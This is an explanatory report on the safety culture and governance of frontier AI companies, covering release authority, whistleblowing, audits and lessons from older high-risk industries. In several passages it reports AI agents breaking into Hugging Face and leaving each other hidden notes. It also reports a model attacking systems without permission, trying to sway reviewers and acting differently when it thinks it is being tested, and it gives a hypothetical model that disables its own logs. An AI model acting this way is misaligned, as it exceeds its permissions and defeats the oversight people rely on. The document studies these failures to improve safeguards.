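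Inquiries in the older industries rarely found a chief executive publicly agreeing with worried staff. Such agreement at Anthropic suggests that people there, at least senior ones, can openly criticise the speed of development, but it doesn't show that the company slows down in response.

OpenAI dismissed three employees on 1 October. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" that it needs to keep its systems safe. Curi's article includes no account from the employees, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI was punishing a serious breach or making an example of critics.

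An AI company has good reasons to protect secrets, including details that could help attackers. But a just culture requires staff to know what the company will punish. The dismissals came two days after the New York Times published its story about the ignored e-mails. The timing doesn't show a connection, but other employees may have suspected one and become less willing to put concerns in writing.

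Some AI researchers have far more power than a factory worker or a junior pilot. Leading researchers are scarce, and companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition on pacing the development of frontier AI. This influence has affected donations and policy, but it may not help an on-call engineer deciding at night whether to stop a test.

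### Who speaks and who stays silent

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said unreleased models had become very hard to control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable. Several feared executives would put profit before safety.

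OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither response contradicts the sources' main claim, but readers can't check what the sources saw, how senior they were or whether they had quarrelled with their managers.

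It is also unclear how common the fears are. Two dozen people at companies with thousands of employees might speak for most of the staff or a small minority. Reporters look for people with something alarming to say, and an employee who thinks the safety team does a good job has little reason to contact them. People who have resigned are also freer to speak, and may want to justify their decision to leave. David Robinson, who called for nuclear-style safeguards after leaving OpenAI's safety team in October, is one of several recent critics who spoke out as they left.

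Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argues that departures are alarming in themselves. People who fear advanced AI have strong reasons to stay at a leading company, where they can study the best models and warn of dangers, so leaving suggests that they have lost hope of changing the company. The argument is reasonable for people such as Leike, who gave that kind of explanation. But Salib goes too far in treating a collapse of OpenAI's commitment to safety as almost the only explanation. People can also leave because they disagree about how much caution is enough, or because another employer offers them more freedom.

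Silence is just as hard to interpret. Employees may say nothing because they are satisfied, own valuable shares or have signed a confidentiality agreement. Departures also change who is left to survey. Suppose all 14 people who left OpenAI's group of 30 had been worried, and the 16 who stayed had not. A survey would have found 47 per cent of the group worried before the departures and nobody worried afterwards, even if the company's safety practices had not changed.

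## Rules, reporting channels and outside reviews at AI companies

By late 2026 the leading AI companies had published safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards the models need. California and the European Union had given some of these rules legal force. Most of the rules ensure that someone senior sees a risk assessment. Few give anyone except top executives the power to stop a release, and outside reviewers mostly publish their findings after the models are in use.

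### Who can block a release

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
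| Who else can block | The board and a separate trust, in one situation | The board's safety committee | Nobody named in the framework |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This extra check is sensible because a company racing its competitors will find that argument the most tempting excuse.

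The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two executives. If either can refuse, the officer has a veto similar to a flight dispatcher's, but if the chief executive prevails, the officer is only an adviser.

OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger on paper. Under commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's rules would allow it. But the committee depends on staff to tell it about problems. In July 2026 even OpenAI's leaders of incident response didn't know that agents were communicating, so directors could hardly have acted on it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

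Once a Google DeepMind model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the company can't make it generally available until its governance body accepts a "safety case", a documented argument that the model is safe enough. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, but outsiders can't see how often the body has rejected a safety case.

All three companies have also left themselves room to do less on safety if competitors are careless. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. Anthropic has rewritten its policy the most for this reason.

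### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The promise seems to have had some effect, since Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025.

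The rules soon conflicted with the work in small ways. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed a few lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval led to rushed work. On 14 May 2025, the same month that it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. Each change had a plausible reason, as the steps in Rasmussen's model of drift usually do. Unlike most drift, these changes appeared in a public log where outsiders could object to them.

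On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the promise itself. It gave three main reasons:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to rule out a confident claim of safety but not enough to prove danger.
- Governments had been slow to act, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness.
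- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that considered the highest level of security for models "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

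The critics have a good case about the promise to pause. The old policy required a pause if a safeguard was impossible to build, and the promise existed for that situation. Anthropic replies that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may be true, but it relies on Anthropic's judgement that it is more careful than its competitors, and they can all reason the same way. Anthropic's first reason is weaker, because when it was unsure about a threshold under the old policy, it applied the stricter safeguards.

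The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

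In place of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. So companies can act on goals that have no legal force, at least when doing so doesn't require giving up a launch.

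Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement is about a single model.

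If a Risk Report covers models that meet the threshold and its public version omits important evidence, Anthropic must get an outside review. Meeting the threshold doesn't require the company to stop anything unless one of the two delay conditions also holds.

### Reporting a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the scaling policy anonymously or by name. They can report it to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a director. The company has to investigate promptly, keep a record and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people raising safety concerns.

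AIWI warns that the reporting policy covers only breaches of the scaling policy. An engineer who thinks the company is testing models too hastily may have nothing to report if the tests meet the written requirements. The two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring before the break-in had this kind of concern. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to make informal inquiries, which might help people who aren't sure whether something counts as a breach.

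Staff also need information before they can object. Since July, Anthropic has had to show its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to everyone with regular clearance. The rest see a version with a few redactions. The company has good reason to limit access to its secrets, but fewer people can now check the full report against what they know.

OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and it opened an anonymous hotline in 2024. Google's staff can use the company's general helpline.

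Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law. In this respect the law improves on the SEC's programme for financial whistleblowers, which rewards only evidence of a broken law, but SB 53 offers no reward.

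Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, saying what they are doing about it, and inform officers and directors every quarter. In both the Challenger and Credit Suisse cases, senior people learned of a problem too late. The quarterly rule addresses that weakness, but it would have been too slow in either case.

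The protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a contractor or an engineer from another team may not qualify. Second, it leaves out many useful warnings about smaller problems. For example, the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police revealed a gap in the monitoring, but it was not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report something illegal.

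SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. The fine is small for these companies, and they can change the framework if they publish the new version and explain the change. Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate compliance document, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't automatically a breach of SB 53.

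### Europe's signs of a healthy risk culture

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples of evidence for this closely follow the Financial Stability Board's indicators for banks. They include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk. Two other examples go further than the Board's indicators. Anonymous surveys should find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it, and people should use the internal reporting channels and see the company act on their reports.

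Those two examples cover much of the path from a concern to a decision. But they are only examples, so a company can sign the code without running a survey. Signing is also voluntary, because a company may show in other ways that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories send their safety documents to the EU's AI Office, which gives the regulator, but not the public, a chance to ask for survey results.

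No frontier AI company is known to have published the results of a validated safety culture survey, or figures on how many safety concerns its staff raised in a year and what became of them. Anthropic should have at least some of these figures, because its board gets quarterly updates on suspected breaches. According to AIWI, the company takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, which also ran the hotlines in Stubben and Welch's study of American companies. Anthropic could therefore probably compare its volume of reports with that of other employers. A low count would be hard to interpret, but publishing it would at least let outsiders ask whether staff trust the channel.

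California may provide the first public figures on employee reports. From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information each year on the reports that covered employees make to the state. The figures will leave out concerns that companies settled internally, which would reveal the most about company culture.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The design resembles the three lines model used in banks.

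*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on in December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check compliance |

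Under the accord, auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards they might audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms similarly.

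Self-policing worked better in nuclear power than sceptics might expect, but at Peach Bottom it achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. The accord gives no one comparable power, though it could still make a difference if an auditor's report reached independent directors who were willing to delay a launch.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will do the audits and calls this a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair because a company that can choose any auditor may choose a lenient one.

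### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside reviews so far come from METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside companies might escape control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Later in 2026, METR examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August.

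On 20 October METR published its review of the report's section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. It considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples the public can't see, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

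That last finding shows what an outside reviewer with access can add, because a reader of the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. The main conclusion is also less reassuring than it sounds, because its argument for safety depends on the models being weak and will no longer hold as they improve.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models of 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the company had already told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

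Anthropic could redact anything in METR's reviews that wasn't already public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that material had been redacted and describe the kinds of evidence affected. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they have to trust INPO's grades, which, unlike METR's conclusions, aren't published.

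Both reviews of the Risk Report came out more than three months after the date they assessed. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and it hopes that reviews will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider the report. Until then, a critical review comes too late to influence the decision it is about, though it can influence the next one.

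### What grades and audits can reveal

The AI Safety Index is an outside review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The institute collects public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades the companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

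Such grades are useful for exposing gaps. If a company has no published whistleblowing policy, outsiders can't check whether it follows one. The grades are much less useful for comparing companies that publish similar documents. OpenAI shared the top grade about seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. One incident doesn't discredit the index, which was never presented as a way to predict incidents, but a panel working from documents could not have known how on-call staff would treat an alert.

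In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine the whole company, including its decisions and the models it uses only internally, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. The auditors would check fast-changing systems continuously, reopen their conclusions after a major release or incident, and assess slower-changing matters, including safety culture, in periodic reviews.

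The proposal ranks audits by how little the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1, the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides. Level 2, the near-term goal for leading developers, requires more confidential information and a broader review of the company. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception, but Brundage and colleagues don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

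They also answer Desai's question by proposing a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of American public companies. Auditors would disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from an AI company, and standard contracts would stop companies from choosing auditors who would give them a favourable verdict. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing. The proposal is also untested, and frequent outside inspections didn't stop Credit Suisse from repeating its mistakes.

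Deeper access would still have helped with the best-documented failure. In June 2026, an auditor who had only OpenAI's documents would have found a safety framework, a system for monitoring models' reasoning and staff on call to answer alerts. The auditor would have needed the system's logs to discover that the monitoring wasn't running on the hacking tests, and would have needed to talk to the two worried employees to learn that executives already knew people were concerned.

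## Which practices carry over to AI companies

In October 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and argued that AI companies should copy the safeguards of nuclear plants and airlines. Many of those safeguards would suit an AI company with little change, especially rules about who must agree before an operation starts. Others depend on things AI companies lack, such as competitors who pay for one another's accidents or a regulator that can shut a company down.

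### Robinson's essay and the replies

Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he criticises iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main objection, that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He adds that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable.

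Robinson also thinks OpenAI lacks people who know a better way. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, in a line Constantin quotes. In three and a half years at OpenAI, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, includes this part of the essay.

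In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he says AI companies should plan carefully and build in redundant safeguards, so that one person's mistake "does not open a door to disaster". He also wants researchers to find ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. Aviation and nuclear power can help with planning and redundancy but have little to offer on how models behave when unobserved.

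One of his examples is a good argument for redundancy. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but they failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nothing stopped the run automatically, whereas the reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down within seconds. The training run continued for two and a half hours until somebody ended it by hand.

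OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had a recent example, having shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week. It also said it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. All of this concerns speed and security, though, and a company could slow down without hiring anyone who has run a dangerous operation.

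Robinson bases his claim about experience on the colleagues he happened to meet, and a count of CVs would be better evidence. Experience in an older industry also doesn't guarantee a good safety culture. NASA had many aerospace engineers before it lost two shuttles, and Credit Suisse had many bankers before it collapsed.

华尔街见闻 reports that two former senior colleagues supported him. Joshua Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, agreed that practices which were good enough a year ago can no longer prevent serious accidents. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research there and co-wrote the auditing proposal, thought iterative deployment may have made sense in the days of GPT-3, a much weaker model from 2020, but no longer does. The pseudonymous commentator roon told Brundage that iterative deployment had been a huge success.

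Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, instead compared AI's progress over a few years to aviation going straight from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. Airlines had time to learn safety lessons from fatal accidents, but Barak thinks AI companies don't.

### When trial and error works

Defenders of iterative deployment have a reasonable case when faults are small. Millions of users will find problems in a week that a company's own testers would miss. A company that held back every improvement for years would also have to release a much stronger system with no experience of the versions in between. Airlines similarly learned about false terrain warnings by using the equipment and pooling their reports.

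The approach becomes more dangerous if the damage from each failure grows faster than the safeguards improve. Suppose one release in ten leads to a serious failure, and the damage from a failure doubles with each new model. The company then has to halve the chance of failure each time to keep the expected damage constant. After five more models, the chance would have to be one in 320. Robinson evidently doubts that companies are improving that fast, and roon is more impressed by how well things have gone so far, but neither offers figures that would settle the question.

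Even a company that kept pace on average could have one failure so bad that nobody can try again. Such a company needs high reliability by Rochlin's criterion.

Barak's comparison is partly an argument for copying aviation's practices. Aviation developed its confidential reporting system only after a fatal crash, and AI companies could copy it and pay only to run it. But much of aviation's progress came from fixing particular hazards, such as aircraft flying into mountains. AI companies can use aviation's methods for finding hazards, but they will have to identify their own.

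### How well anyone understands the hazard

Nuclear engineers know which accident they most need to prevent and, for the most part, how it could happen, so a plant's licence can give the crew exactly two hours to repair its emergency generators. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends that AI companies build a safety culture and learn from high-reliability organisations. It also notes that reactors and rockets have had disasters even though they rest on well-established theory, which AI lacks.

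David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) identifies a further obstacle, which is that people in the field disagree about which risks should come first and have no standard safety practices. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants to prevent a meltdown, but at an AI company one engineer may worry about models escaping control and another about biased hiring tools. Both would support a slogan such as "safety first" but disagree about how to spend the safety budget.

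Test results are also harder to interpret for AI models than for physical parts such as O-rings, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the model began attacking the software supply chain without permission. According to 华尔街见闻, it developed and tried out attack tools in about 39 per cent of runs, and tried to influence human reviewers in about 25 per cent. It often reasoned that the environment was a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would do the same to real systems or attacked only because it thought nothing was at stake. Apollo Research, which also tests models, concluded that good behaviour by Astra in its tests couldn't show whether the model was aligned.

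The older industries understood their hazards less well than they thought. Soviet operators didn't know that lowering the control rods could speed up the reaction, and staff at Credit Suisse distrusted their own bank's estimates of what a client's default might cost. AI companies can therefore adopt some of these industries' practices even if they understand their own hazards poorly, but they have reason to prefer practices that still work when nobody can explain the problem, such as conservative decision-making in nuclear control rooms.

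### Feedback and routine

AI companies get better feedback than airlines in one respect. A pilot has to notice a mistake, remember it and decide to report it, whereas an AI company can record nearly everything its models do. Anthropic could search its old transcripts for incidents it had missed. But such records help only if someone examines them, as was the case with the FAA's radar tracks near Washington.

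An AI company's feedback goes out of date quickly. If a model completes 300,000 tasks without a certain kind of failure, the failure rate is below about one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. This estimate applies only to that model on those tasks. Its successor may have new capabilities, so the count has to start again. An airline that buys a new type of aircraft still has the same pilots, airports and weather, so much of its experience still applies. Banks are more like AI companies, because by the time a new kind of loan goes bad, the bank may be selling something else.

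The work is also less repetitive. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average one every three or four months. At that rate, a company can write a standard launch procedure and improve it, but its staff won't know it as well as a flight crew knows its take-off checks. Training runs and experiments vary even more.

Robinson, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, blames recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". But flexibility isn't always a fault. American aircraft carrier crews were flexible about who did a job and how to plan the day, but they still checked the settings before every landing. An AI company could similarly let its researchers choose experiments freely but require working monitoring before any experiment starts.

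### Competitors and regulators

Nuclear companies put up with harsh criticism from one another partly because they would all have to pay if one of them had an accident. AI companies have no such arrangement. Anthropic didn't have to pay when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and might have gained customers.

AI companies' reputations are linked to some extent, because each incident makes the public and politicians more suspicious of the whole industry. This may help explain why Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and why Altman backed the plan, as Constantin reports. But AI companies compete for the same customers, unlike most of the electricity companies that founded INPO. An agreement among competitors to slow down may also break competition law.

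Peer pressure has a poor record without an authority behind it. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, criticism from INPO, the industry's own oversight body, had little effect until the NRC, the federal regulator, shut the plant down.

No American agency has a similar standing power over AI companies' operations. California's fines are small for these companies. The federal government can restrict a particular model through laws with other purposes, such as export controls. The European Commission can require a company to restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. But much of the danger comes earlier, during training and internal tests, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

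### How much time there is

High reliability usually takes years to build. In posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022 and 2023, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the site, urged AI companies to study high-reliability organisations. He also warned that the companies' plans to develop powerful AI cautiously, step by step, would require a kind of organisation that is hard to create quickly. The hospital group that reported no serious safety events took nine years to reach that point, and even that result is uncertain.

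AI companies may not have nine years. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. He also thinks no current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under human control.

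This is one expert's estimate, and nobody can check it in advance. But if the true chance is even a tenth as high, a company shouldn't rely on reforms that take a decade. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. The pause would also give them more time for other precautions.

Robinson's account suggests that staff rarely have time even to consider big changes because they are always rushing to the next launch. Kroll and colleagues warn about this kind of permanent rush work. Robinson concludes that pressure for safety has to come from outside.

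Some changes are much faster than a nine-year reform. In Zohar's trials, supervisors talked more about safety within weeks of getting feedback. A company could take just an afternoon to adopt a new rule about who signs off a launch, but it would need longer to find out whether anyone dared to use it.

### Which practices to copy

The table sorts practices by how well they fit these conditions. The judgements are rough because no AI company has published a test of any of these practices.

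| Practice | How well it carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve the start of an operation | With little change | Launches are infrequent, so a veto costs little |
| People who want to continue must show that it is safe | With little change | It works even if nobody can explain the problem |
| Automatic shutdown after a severe alarm | With little change | Software can stop a training run faster than people can |
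| A set route past the line manager, with a reply to every report | With little change | It depends on managers, not on the technology |
| Confidential reports shared across the industry | After redesign | Few companies, and details that could help attackers |
| Inspections by experts from other companies | After redesign | The inspectors would work for direct competitors |
| Safety management systems | After redesign | The list of hazards may be wrong for the next model |
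| Bonuses that the company can take back | After redesign | Much of the staff's wealth is in shares, which reward fast growth |
| A clean record as proof of safety | Probably fails | The models change before the record is long enough |
| Culture surveys as the main warning | Probably fails | They can miss habits that staff consider normal, and worried staff may have left |
| Peer pressure with no regulator behind it | Probably fails | Competitors don't pay for one another's accidents |

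Shared reporting would be worth redesigning for AI companies. For example, an engineer might see agents leaving one another notes on an internal service, as an OpenAI team did in May 2026. The engineer would report this to a neutral body, which would remove the company's name and anything an attacker could use, then warn the other companies within a week. Those companies could then check their own systems, much as publishers correct a confusing chart after a pilot reports it to NASA.

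Anonymity would be harder to protect in a reporting scheme for AI companies than in aviation. The United States has about 70 scheduled airlines but only a handful of frontier AI companies, and a report about an unusual model might identify the company, or even the team. Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because it can spare them a penalty from the FAA. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so the scheme would have to protect them from dismissal.

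Inspections by outside experts have a similar problem. INPO borrows a large part of each inspection team from other plants, but OpenAI is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers study its training methods for two weeks. Independent inspectors could do the work instead, as METR has begun to. But staff would not hear criticism from people who do the same job, which is one of the advantages of INPO's inspections.

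AI companies also have to decide how to handle reports from their own AI systems. Dietterich suggested that AI systems could help people look for anomalies and near misses, and agents could check far more logs than people can. But Reason's just culture works by reassuring people that honest reports won't harm their careers, and this doesn't apply to agents because they have no careers. A company would need another way to decide whether to trust an agent's reports, such as planting known faults and counting how many it reports. As with other tests of models, the results may be misleading if the agent can tell which faults are planted.

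### An objection 48 hours before launch

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company plans to release a model at 10 am on Thursday. At 10 am on Tuesday, its evaluation team objects because, in 3 of 200 test runs, the model switched off the logs of its actions, apparently to finish a task sooner. The company's limit for this behaviour is one run in 1,000. The team wants to delay the launch by five days to find out whether the model would do the same in ordinary use. The head of product replies that the test was artificial and that a competitor is launching next week.

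Even three bad runs suggest that the true rate is above the limit, but they don't show that the model would hurt anyone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate is about 0.3 to 4.3 per cent, and its lower end is three times the limit.

Each day of delay costs the company $4 million in sales.

| Rule | Who decides | What happens on Thursday | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dispatch authority | The launch director and the head of evaluation, who must both sign | No launch, unless both accept a safer plan | $20 million, or less with a limited release |
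| Reactor shutdown authority | Any qualified evaluator can stop the launch; a review decides when to resume | No launch until the review is satisfied | $20 million or more, with no upper limit |
| Three lines model | Risk managers object, but an executive or committee may overrule them | Depends on whether anyone waives the limit | Nothing if somebody does, $20 million if not |

Under the dispatch rule, the head of evaluation can block a release by withholding a signature, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. This gives the launch director a reason to look for a compromise. They might release the model on Thursday as a chatbot and hold back the version that can act on its own, much as a dispatcher and captain might choose another route. At the pace of Robinson's 12 launches, delaying each one by five days would add up to about 17 days a year, so the company could accept a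 fairly cautious evaluator.

The reactor rule is even more cautious, because a junior evaluator could stop the launch without asking anyone. Restarting is more difficult, because reactor staff first find the cause of the shutdown, such as a faulty valve, while researchers may never find out why a model switches off its logs. The company would need a different condition for resuming, for example that the model can no longer access the logs.

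This authority is more useful during tests and after release, when waiting for a second signature could be dangerous. An engineer who sees agents reaching the internet should be able to stop them at once. Stopping a model is also simpler than shutting down a nuclear reactor, which keeps producing heat afterwards, and customers can often go back to the previous version. Stopping the model would not affect copies that somebody had already stolen.

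Judging by banks such as Credit Suisse, the three lines model protects the public least of these practices. At an AI company, risk managers could report that an AI system exceeds the risk limit, only for a committee to hear that the figures come from an artificial test, grant a 30-day exception and ask for a report. The launch would go ahead, and internal auditors would later discover that nobody wrote the report. The three lines model works better if only the head of risk can grant exceptions, in writing and with a copy to the board. Its advantage over the other practices is that risk managers set the limit months earlier, when nobody has a launch date to defend.

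Whether a five-day delay is worth $20 million depends on who would pay for an accident. Suppose the fault, if real, would cause $1 billion of damage, and the extra tests have an even chance of catching it in time. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real is above 4 per cent. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay is worthwhile for the company only above 40 per cent. At 10 per cent, launching on Thursday would therefore serve its shareholders' interests at everyone else's expense.

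There is good reason to give the evaluator's signature legal force, as federal rules do for the airline dispatcher's signature. An AI company's chief executive could change an internal rule at any time. Even if the rule were part of the company's published safety framework, California would give the company 30 days to disclose the change.
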